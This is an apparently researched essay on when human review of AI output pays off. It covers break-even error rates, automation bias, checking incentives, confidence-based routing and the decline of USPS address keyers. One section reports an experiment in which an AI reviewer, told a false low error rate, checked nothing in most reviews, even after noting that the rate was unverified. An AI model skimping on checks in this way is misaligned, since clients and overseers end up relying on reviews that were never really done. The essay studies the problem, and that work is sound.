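Advice from a computer can worsen people's judgments through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced,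 who would cost more to use as checkers, did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

Both effects are likely to get stronger as an AI becomes more accurate, because its errors are rarer and its users have more reason to trust it. These experiments used images, so the exact rates may not apply to people who read contracts or reports. An AI reviewer in an experiment by Lijo also checked less when told that the drafts were usually right.

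The effect on the value of a human check is easy to calculate:

review time per error caught = review time ÷ (AI error rate × share of errors caught)

Suppose a review takes 109 minutes, as in GDPval, and reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. If half of the drafts contain an error, the firm pays for about four hours of review per error caught. If only one draft in a hundred contains an error, it pays for about 260 hours. Most of this increase comes from having fewer errors to find. Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which raises the hours per error caught by about a third.

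Reviewers' weaker performance matters more for safety. A firm that had measured its reviewers when errors were common would expect them to miss 7% of errors. Once the AI's error rate had fallen to 1%, the firm would therefore expect seven errors to get through in every 10,000 drafts, but the reviewers would actually let through 30. If a client could tolerate ten, the firm would believe it was meeting the client's standard while letting through three times the limit.

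In practice the check may be much weaker than this. A person who has to approve 300 documents in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. The firm pays a salary and can show that a human approved everything, but few documents will have had a real review. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but this doesn't give reviewers more time. A nominal check can even do harm if colleagues are less careful because they think someone else has already checked the work.

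A firm can test how well its review works by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, which also gives the screeners something to find. But Lijo cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, a reviewer who passes the test may still miss too many of them.

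## The error rate at which checking stops paying

When the error rate falls below a break-even point, a check costs more than the errors it would catch. Simple arithmetic gives that point and shows how suddenly human work would end there.

A firm can have a person do a task by hand, have a person review an AI's attempt, or use the attempt without review. It can compare these options by measuring each in minutes. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, V the time a review takes, R the time to repair an error the reviewer finds, c the time lost to an uncaught error, and q the AI's error rate. Assume for now that people working by hand make no errors, that the reviewer catches every error, and that running the AI costs almost nothing.

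| Arrangement | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|
| By hand | H |
| AI with review | V + q × R |
| AI without review | q × c |

Reviewing costs less than not reviewing when V + q × R is less than q × c, which is true whenever q is above this rate:

break-even error rate = V ÷ (c − R)

Each time a reviewer finds an error, the firm saves c − R, because it pays for a repair instead of the damage. For the banker who needs two hours to check a merger model and one hour to repair it, the break-even error rate is 10% if an escaped error causes a loss equivalent to 21 hours of work. If the loss is equivalent to 210 hours, the break-even rate falls to about 1%.

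The same table shows when AI is worth using. Building the merger model by hand takes five hours, while checking and repairing an AI draft takes three, so AI saves time even if every draft contains an error. If every error forced the banker to start again, R would be five hours, and AI would save time only if fewer than 60% of drafts were wrong.

As an AI improves, work tends to pass from people to AI with review, and later to AI alone. But if checking takes as long as doing the work, AI with review never saves time. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write an opinion and another five to check one, and a wrong opinion costs the firm as much as 1,000 hours of a lawyer's time. On cost alone, the firm would have lawyers write every opinion until the AI's error rate fell below 0.5%, then use the AI's opinions unchecked, with no review stage in between. If lawyers themselves got 1% of opinions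 wrong, the switch would come sooner, at 1.5%. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) makes a similar distinction in financial document work: a tool is worth using even with full review where checking takes much less effort than producing, but not where it takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

Factories have used this kind of rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, as Baudin (2017) explains. If the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every piece, and otherwise it should inspect none. Inspecting half of them is never cheapest, because if inspecting one piece saves money, so does inspecting the next one from the same supply.

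Deming's rule depends on conditions that AI users often lack. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumption that a final test will catch any product with a defective part, so the factory learns what a missed defect costs. A firm that sends out an unchecked report may never learn what its errors cost. Even in factories, inspection did not always end. Papadakis found that practice in several manufacturing cases followed Deming's rule, but that in some of them the process never became good enough to stop inspecting everything.

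### When the checker can choose how long to look

A reviewer can also skim a draft, or check only the figures that matter most. In Lijo's model of checking, the worker decides how long to look. The model borrows from search theory, which analysts for the US Navy worked out in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes k minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

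share of errors caught = 1 − e^(−V ÷ k)

If k is five minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in 15. Every extra five minutes catches 63% of the remaining errors, so each one finds fewer errors than the one before.

A sensible checker continues for as long as the next minute saves more than a minute. The first minute has a chance of roughly q ÷ k of finding an error, which would save c − R minutes. It is therefore worth spending only if the AI error rate is above this threshold:

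break-even error rate = k ÷ (c − R)

Above that rate, the best time to spend is:

checking time = k × ln(q ÷ break-even error rate)

Lijo gives an example where k is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes. The break-even error rate, below which the worker should not check at all, is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. The worker should check for about 18 minutes if the AI error rate is 30%, 12 minutes if it is 10%, and less than one minute if it is 1%.

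In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below break-even. The checker always stops when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%, because another minute of checking would then cost more than it saves. Worse drafts take longer to reach that point. The checker misses about 3% of the errors when the AI's error rate is 30% and about 85% when it is 1%, but in both cases 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error.

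If faster work leads the firm to produce more, its clients will receive more errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

Making errors easier to find improves quality, but it can also keep a person involved for longer. Suppose links to the original documents cut k from five minutes to one. At an AI error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to four, and the share of finished drafts with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. The break-even rate falls by the same amount, so the AI's error rate has to drop to 0.17%, rather than 0.85%, before the firm can stop checking.

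These results depend on the worker knowing the AI's error rate. Suppose it is 30% and the worker believes it is 3%. The worker saves about 12 minutes per draft by checking less, but ten times as many errors escape, and the firm loses 33.5 minutes per draft once it has dealt with them. A worker who instead thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about seven minutes. A firm that is unsure of its AI's error rate should therefore err toward more checking.

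The exact formulas also depend on the search law. If checkers stop at the first error they find, the rate of escaped errors falls slightly as AI gets worse, from 0.84% at an AI error rate of 2% to 0.6% at 30%. The model also holds k constant, although people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that verifying highly accurate output can therefore become more expensive. If k doubled to ten minutes as errors became rarer, the break-even rate would rise to 1.7%, and people should stop checking sooner.

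### Gradual decline or sudden drop

In Lijo's model, human time falls gradually as the AI error rate approaches the break-even rate, rather than dropping sharply when it crosses that rate, as the argument for sudden change assumes. If the AI error rate halves every year, the best checking time shrinks by about three and a half minutes a year until it reaches zero, so a check takes only a few seconds just before the firm stops checking.

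The result changes if nobody can shorten the check. Suppose a review always takes 27 minutes and catches every error, and each catch saves about 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is then 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The table compares this fixed check with the flexible one in Lijo's example.

| AI error rate | Flexible check | Drafts with an escaped error | Fixed check | Drafts with an escaped error |
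|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% | 27 minutes | 0% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 27 minutes | 0% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 0.85% | 27 minutes | 0% |
| 4% | 8 minutes | 0.85% | 0 minutes | 4% |
| 1% | 1 minute | 0.85% | 0 minutes | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |

With the fixed check, the reviewer saves no time as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 5%. At 4%, the firm stops checking and the reviewer saves all 27 minutes. The finished work then gets worse, because errors the reviewer used to catch now reach the client. If the client tolerated errors in only 1% of drafts, the reviewer would save the same 27 minutes, but only once the AI's error rate fell to 1%.

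Most real checks probably lie between these extremes. A reviewer has to open the files and find out what the client asked for before looking for errors, and can then decide how long to look. The longer this preparation takes, the more human time drops when the AI error rate falls below the break-even rate. Adding five minutes of preparation to Lijo's example raises the break-even rate from 0.85% to about 2.7%, and human time drops there from about 11 minutes to zero. Adding only one minute raises the break-even rate to 1.5%, and the drop is about four minutes.

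That fixed part can be large. A bank may require someone to read every page of a prospectus, and checking half of a legal argument may be of little use if the flaw lies in how its parts fit together. If reviewers could skip none of the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts spent on an average task, and each error caught saved 600 minutes, checking would take more time than it saved once the AI's error rate fell below about 18%. Long reviews that can't be shortened would therefore end earliest and most abruptly, unless the errors are also very costly. In a real workload, the change would be more gradual because some cases would reach the threshold before others.

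### Why a worker may stop before the employer wants

In practice, unlike in the examples so far, the worker spends the time on checks while the employer or its clients suffer most of the damage from errors. Suppose that in Lijo's example the worker bears only a tenth of the damage from an escaped error, 60 minutes instead of 600. The worker's break-even rate is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. At an AI error rate of 9%, the employer would want a 12-minute check that left errors in fewer than 1% of drafts, but the worker would rather not check, and 9% of drafts would go out with an error.

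*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict in more detail. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and pass on the result unchecked. The worker chooses the option with the best personal balance of success, failure and effort. In the basic model, the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, for much the same reason that Deming's factory inspects every piece or none. A very small change in the AI's accuracy or the worker's skill can therefore make the worker switch from manual work to delegation, with or without checking.

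In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65%. A correct result instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. For one such worker, doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 2.5 units. Delegating to the AI without checking saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units, so the worker comes out 1.1 ahead. The employer loses 2.6 units and gains back only 0.75, because it counts just 30% of the worker's effort as its own, so it ends up 1.85 behind.

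The worker could check the AI's output instead, but that also takes effort. With these numbers, checking is worth the effort for the worker only if they are about eight times as good at it as they would need to be for the employer to want it done. A worker who is slow at the task and poor at spotting errors will delegate without checking, and this may be rational for them.

A better AI can lower the quality of the finished work. If its success rate in this example rises from 65% to 70%, some fast workers who used to do the task by hand will find it worth delegating. Those who are poor at checking will delegate without checking the output, and their success rate will fall from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking makes such losses rarer, but only if the employer can observe the checking.

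The sharp jumps come partly from the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as workers rely more on the AI, some workers delegate only part of the time, and mixing easy and hard tasks blurs the boundaries further. But checking effort itself can jump from zero if the first few minutes of a check find almost nothing, much as it would with a fixed cost. The team applied the model to data from one radiologist but did not test whether real workers' behavior jumps this way.

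Paying workers for accurate results does not easily solve the problem, because a check improves the result only when the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, a bonus for correct work rewards checking less often. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI error rate approaches zero. A simple bonus for each correct result has to grow in inverse proportion to the error rate. To make a ten-minute check worthwhile, the bonus must be worth 100 minutes of the worker's time when one draft in ten is wrong, and 1,000 minutes when one in a hundred is.

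Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's drafts and paying workers a bonus only for the planted errors they correct. If one draft in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus worth 200 minutes' pay makes the ten-minute check worthwhile for the worker however accurate the AI is, and costs the employer at most ten minutes' pay per draft on average. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to look only for them.

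If a firm doesn't find a cheap way to motivate its reviewers, each check costs more than its length suggests, which raises the break-even error rate. Firms may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or dropping oversight and accepting occasional failures, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

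Some experiments suggest that people check less when AI is better. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) found that recruiters were more likely to leave the work to an algorithm when its advice was better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, so reduced effort does not always mean blind trust. Where it does, a firm may believe that its reviewers still check everything when the work has in effect become unreviewed automation.

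### How an AI reviewer decided when to check

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, whose effort is easier to measure than a person's. The drafts were briefs with nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each error that got through as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

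In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of the reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in all of them.

When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it still caught about a third of the planted errors, because it was good at guessing which figure to check. At an error rate of 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes more per draft than a full check. The reviewer seems to have weighed a full check against no check and ignored the options in between. A sudden drop in checking can therefore come from the way a reviewer decides, or the rule a firm gives it, even where partial checks would work.

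Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, no errors reached the client. The false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

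The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the problem was too few lookups rather than poor judgement. For a firm that uses AI to review AI, an out-of-date error rate in the instructions could do as much damage as a weak reviewer.

The experiment used one model, one kind of brief and planted errors, and it was large enough to detect only big effects. The reviewer's instructions also stated its costs, so its switch near the error rate those costs implied is unsurprising. People rarely have such figures, so the results provide little evidence of how people would behave. The experiment also didn't test whether the share of escaped errors stays constant as AI improves, because nine lookups were enough to catch every error.

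### Proving that the AI is good enough

Even a firm that knows its break-even rate has to find out whether its AI is below it. Lijo applies the same rule of thumb that gave about 300,000 error-free audits for drug doses, again at 95% confidence:

clean audits needed = 3 ÷ break-even error rate

For a break-even rate of 0.85%, the exact number of drafts to audit is 352. A team that produces ten drafts a week would need about eight months to audit that many, while one that produces 1,000 a day could finish in a morning.

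An AI that is only slightly better than break-even will probably fail the test. If its error rate is half the break-even rate, it has about a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. To have a 90% chance, it needs an error rate of about 0.03%, some 28 times lower than the break-even rate. The firm could allow one error, but it would then need about 560 audits. The firm may therefore start using the AI without review long after the AI has become good enough for it.

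Whether the proof is worth the effort depends on the kind of check. In Lijo's example with flexible checks, ordinary reviews cannot serve as audits, because at an AI error rate of 1% they take 50 seconds and miss most errors. An audit that catches 99% of errors takes 23 minutes, and the proof requires 352 of them, or 135 hours. Dropping the 50-second check would save that much time only after nearly 10,000 drafts, so many firms would do better to keep it. With the fixed 27-minute check, about 67 clean audits are enough. The firm is already doing these full reviews, so it only has to record the results, and once it has the proof it saves 27 minutes on every draft.

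Firms that don't record how often their AI makes errors can keep paying for reviews they don't need. Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI that wrote the drafts for Lijo's experiment, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. This puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check breaks even. A reviewer unaware of this record checked every figure in 20 of the briefs and corrected none. Drafting and reviewing a brief this way cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write it alone, and took about three times as long.

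A firm also can no longer rely on its earlier audits once it switches to a new model or starts giving the old one a different kind of work. Deming's rule assumes, as Papadakis points out, that the factory monitors its process and keeps out any batch made while something was wrong. If a vendor replaces its model every six months, the team with ten drafts a week will never complete its 352.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how much a lack of evidence can hold automation back. In the system it studies, one AI answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Human experts evaluate a trial set, and the firm may then release answers that score above a cutoff without review if the evaluations show an error rate below 5%. As the experts evaluated more answers, the share of questions the system could handle without a person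 rose from 2.5% to 24.17% on average, although neither AI had changed. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, far below the limit, because the method approves a cutoff only when the evidence for it is strong.

The need for proof can also make human review time drop suddenly where the economics alone would not. If a regulator or a cautious firm requires a full 23-minute audit of every draft until the evidence is complete, reviewers cannot shorten their checks as the AI improves. Human time then stays at 23 minutes per draft through the 352nd clean audit and falls to zero on the next draft.

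## Sorting easy cases from hard ones in document processing

A firm can use the break-even rate for a single kind of case to decide whether to check every output or none, but most workloads contain many kinds. Software reads typed invoices from regular suppliers far more reliably than creased, handwritten ones, so a firm that can tell them apart can limit its checks to the handwritten ones.

A common way to sort easy cases from hard ones is to route them by confidence. The system scores how likely each of its answers is to be right. High-scoring answers are used without review, and people handle the rest. The US Census Bureau planned to do this for its 2000 census, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998). Software would read the handwriting on scanned forms and rank each result as high or low confidence. High-confidence results would go on to the next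 stage, while data-entry workers would check the low-confidence ones and correct any errors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the system had exceeded its goals for reading accuracy, according to Nextgov's *Census system captures GAO praise* (2000).

The firm has to decide how low a score should send a case to a person. If reviewers catch every error, the cheapest rule is to review a case when:

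probability of an error > review cost ÷ cost of an escaped error

The cutoff for reviewing a case is the break-even rate applied to that case alone. If repairs cost something, the firm subtracts that from the cost of an escaped error, as before. With a $2 review and a $50 error, the cutoff is 4%, so a person should look at any invoice with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The cutoff can differ between cases. If a mistake on one invoice would cost $5,000 and review still costs $2, the cutoff is 0.04%. If a $50 mistake takes $20 of an expert's time to find, it is 40%.

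The rule comes from early work on machines that read text. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected losses, and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. Researchers now call this a reject option. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

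To apply Chow's rule, a system only has to put each case on the correct side of a cutoff, so it doesn't need a precise probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which rejecting a case costs a fifth as much as getting it wrong. The system should then answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

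### An example with 10,000 invoices

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 invoices and makes errors in 400 of them. As before, a review costs $2 and an escaped error costs $50. The AI's scores divide the invoices into two groups:

| Group | Invoices | Invoices with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

Reviewing every invoice costs $20,000. Reviewing none also costs $20,000, because 400 errors go uncaught at $50 each. The average error rate is at break-even, so a firm that knew only the average would have no reason to prefer either option.

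If the firm reviews only the doubtful invoices, it pays $4,000 for reviews and loses $2,000 to the 40 errors in the high-confidence group, for a total of $6,000. Reviewers have 80% less to do, even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

Routing also makes the remaining reviews more productive. The firm spends about $11 on review for each error caught, compared with $50 if it reviewed every invoice. Reviewers find an error in nearly one invoice in five instead of one in 25, which should help them stay alert.

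### When the scores are wrong

These savings depend on how well the scores separate good answers from bad ones. If the scores were no better than random, the 8,000 "confident" invoices would contain 320 errors, and routing would cost $20,000, the same as reviewing everything or nothing. If the confident group contained 160 errors, routing would cost $12,000, so even mediocre scores can save money.

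Taking the scores literally causes a bigger problem when they aren't calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 99% of the answers scored at 99% are correct. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 invoices at 99% but gets only 90% of them right. The firm passes them all because a 1% risk is below its 4% cutoff. It then loses $5,000 to 100 errors that it could have caught for $2,000. Scores that are too low also waste money. If the AI scores 1,000 invoices at 90% but gets 99% right, the firm spends $2,000 on reviews to prevent $500 of damage.

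Chow's rule gives the best result only when the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI.

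A firm can correct the scores if it has a record of past cases and their outcomes. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. A score that had been consistently too high would then drop to the right level.

This correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a system to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. More training examples won't necessarily help, because the information may not be on the page. Or the case may be new, such as an invoice in a layout that wasn't in the system's training data. The system's usual score may not show that a case is new, so a firm may need a separate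 test of how closely each case resembles the training data.

A firm may also be slow to notice when its scores have become unreliable, because nobody reviews the confident cases. It can guard against this by checking a random sample of them. In the invoice example, if 75 randomly chosen confident invoices contain no errors, the firm can be 95% sure that the error rate among all confident invoices is below 4%. The check costs only $150, so the firm can afford to repeat it whenever the AI or the mix of invoices changes.

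### How varied cases turn a cliff into a slope

Review work can end gradually because easy cases reach the break-even error rate before hard ones. Suppose a firm has five equal groups of invoices, and the AI's error rates on them are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, an average of 31%. The error rate in every group halves each year as the AI improves, while the break-even rate stays at 4%. The table compares this firm with one whose invoices all start with a 31% error rate.

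| Year | Average error rate | Share reviewed if all invoices are alike | Share reviewed if invoices vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

With identical invoices, all the review work disappears in the third year. With varied invoices, it starts to shrink in the first year and disappears in the fifth. A firm with many small groups of invoices would have an even smoother decline.

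Review work again drops sharply if the AI can't separate hard invoices from easy ones, because the firm then has to review all of them until the average error rate falls below 4%. An AI that is poor at flagging its own errors therefore keeps reviewers busy for longer and then displaces them more suddenly. Review work can also fall steeply if most cases are about equally difficult, as they might be if nearly all of a firm's invoices came from the same accounting software.

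### Which cases people should keep

Chow's rule assumes that a person will settle the hard cases correctly. Agarwal and colleagues tested what happens when people make mistakes too. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

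In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. The team used these answers to work out how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. When the estimate was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI.

The team used these results to design several ways of dividing the work. In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also shows how accurate the AI was when working alone. Times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

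| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People who see one of three broad AI ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People who see the AI's exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

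The best arrangement automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. But showing them the estimate added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People learn little from an estimate close to 50%. The estimate helped much more when people had to decide every case, because they then also saw the confident estimates.

Dividing the cases worked better than having people check everything with AI advice, and it took less than half the time. However, the participants were amateurs recruited online, and specialists might add more on the hard cases. The statements had no consequences outside the experiment, and the policies were designed only to maximize correct answers, without accounting for the value of people's time.

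Reviewers' errors also change the rule for invoices. If reviewers leave errors in 3% of the invoices they check, a review saves less, and the cutoff rises from 4% to 7%. Cases that are hard for AI may also be hard for people, and sending those to a reviewer would improve accuracy less than a firm might expect.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how a better AI would change the division of work. They combined their data on people with new estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access. By itself, the model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because in a sample of 20 apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

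With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The gain in accuracy from involving people would shrink proportionally more, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People would therefore make about 35 judgements for each extra correct answer, up from about 20 with GPT-4o. A firm that had to pay for those judgements might well automate the remaining 13.9% too, so human work could decline gradually and then drop to zero in one small step.

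### When reviewers are busy

A fixed price for each review also assumes that a reviewer is always available. But a firm has a limited team, and each case it sends to review delays the others. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model this problem mathematically and prove that the best cutoff for sending a case to review rises as the queue grows, so the AI handles riskier cases alone when reviewers are busy.

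In the invoice example, if sending another invoice to a busy team costs $2 in labour and causes $3 of delay to other invoices, the total cost is $5, and the cutoff for human review rises from a 4% chance of error to 10%. An invoice with a 7% chance of error would then skip review when the team is busy, though a person would check it at quieter times.

The model also covers periods when the AI is less reliable, for example because the cases have changed. The same score then implies a greater risk of error, so the best policy is to send more cases to people. Suppose a team can review 2,000 invoices a day and a new tax form pushes 3,000 a day above the cutoff. The backlog grows by 1,000 a day until the firm hires reviewers, repairs the AI or accepts more errors. Wang and Rachev find that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without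 the queue growing indefinitely.

A firm needs more reviewers than an average day requires if it wants to handle periods when unusually many documents need review. It may therefore cut staff more slowly than the share of documents processed without human review rises.

### How address reading changed postal jobs

The US Postal Service (USPS) has routed hard cases to people on a large scale. Its machines read the address on a letter and print a barcode that other machines use to sort it. In the 1990s, when a machine couldn't read an address, it sent an image to a remote encoding centre. A worker there, known as a keyer, typed enough of the address for a machine to print the barcode.

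At first this partial automation created jobs. USPS decided in 1991 to hire contractors for the work, partly because it expected better machines to phase the work out. By 1995 it no longer expected this, according to GAO's *Postal Service* (1995). GAO estimated that USPS would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 keyers to handle 23 billion images a year. A separate GAO report that December (1995) found that temporary staff at the centres accounted for the largest increase in USPS's noncareer workforce.

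The machines' read rate for handwritten addresses then rose from 23% soon after the first systems arrived to 52% by 1998, and reached the 70% target set for 2000, according to Mailing Systems Technology. A machine can raise its read rate by accepting more doubtful readings, but USPS seems to have guarded against this. Mayer (1999) reported in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* that one contract rewarded the supplier for both higher read rates and fewer errors.

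Srihari and Setlur report in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* that the share of mail the computers could encode rose from 35% in 1996 to 90% in 2004. As the computers improved, the number of pieces that needed a person fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion, and the number of centres fell from 55 in 1998 to 15.

Human work depends on the share of cases left over, so small gains in the straight-through share can matter more than they appear to. If the volume of mail stays the same, raising the straight-through share from 35% to 90% cuts human work by 85%, because the unread share falls from 65% to 10%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the remaining work. In the postal figures, the number of pieces that needed a person fell by 75% rather than 85%, which suggests that the computers were also handling more mail.

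The centres once employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), a magazine for letter carriers. By 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre was still open. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) and USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) give later figures for its workload and staff.

| Year | Images per day | Staff | Images per worker per day | Source |
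|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.5 million | 1,600 | 3,400 | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2022 | 3.0 million | 870 | 3,400 | The Postal Record |
| 2024 | 2.3 million | 730 | 3,200 | USPS |

The staff numbers are approximate, and the 2022 figure counts only keyers, but staffing fell nearly in proportion to the number of images. Between 2015 and 2024, images fell by 58% and staff by 54%. The machines could read about 99% of letters at the start of this period, and USPS gave the same figure for addresses at the end, so one could not have predicted the loss of half the jobs from the read rate.

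Better software was one reason the other centres closed, and USPS says a big decline in handwritten letters was another. The figures therefore show that staffing followed the number of hard cases, but not how many jobs the technology alone removed.

The decline was gradual nationally but sudden for many workers. Because images can be sent to a centre anywhere, USPS could close whole sites and move their work elsewhere instead of shrinking every site a little. When one centre closed, WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported that more than 50 regular postal workers would transfer to other facilities and others would lose their jobs. Officials said the workers losing their jobs did not count as full-time employees because the centre had always been temporary.

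### What the remaining cases cost

In 1994 and 1995, having people type in addresses from images of letters cost USPS about $28 per 1,000 images, according to GAO. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* reported that, some years later, sorting 1,000 letters cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. When a machine couldn't read an address, it was therefore probably much cheaper to have a person read it and a machine do the rest than to sort the letter by hand.

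The machines handled the easy addresses, and the centre's manager, Barbara Batin, told The Postal Record that the images left for people took a little more time. Yet keyers averaged 879 images an hour in 2022, up from 729 in USPS's own centres in 1994 and 1995. Better tools may have made up for the harder cases. Early keyers had to walk to a different terminal to work on another city's mail, while later ones could handle images from the whole country at one desk.

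When the last centre opened in 1994, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that it was expected to run for ten years, but it was still open after 30. It took over difficult work from the centres that closed, such as change-of-address mail, and took on new work with customs forms and labelling images for AI. Packages also added work, since in 2015 computers could read only about 80% of them. Demand peaked around Christmas, when many keyers worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for most of a month, so staffing for the yearly average would have left too few keyers in December.

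Addresses are unusually well suited to automation. A computer can compare what it reads with a list of real addresses, and a keyer needs only about four seconds for each one it can't match. In other work, the leftover cases may take much longer than the ones the AI handles. Suppose an insurer's staff spend ten minutes on an average claim, or about 1,670 hours on 10,000 claims. If an AI settles 95% of the claims and the other 500 take an hour each, the staff still have 500 hours of work, so the AI saves only about 70% of their time. The insurer also needs people who can deal with the hardest claims all day.

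## When better AI reorganises a whole job at once, and when it does not

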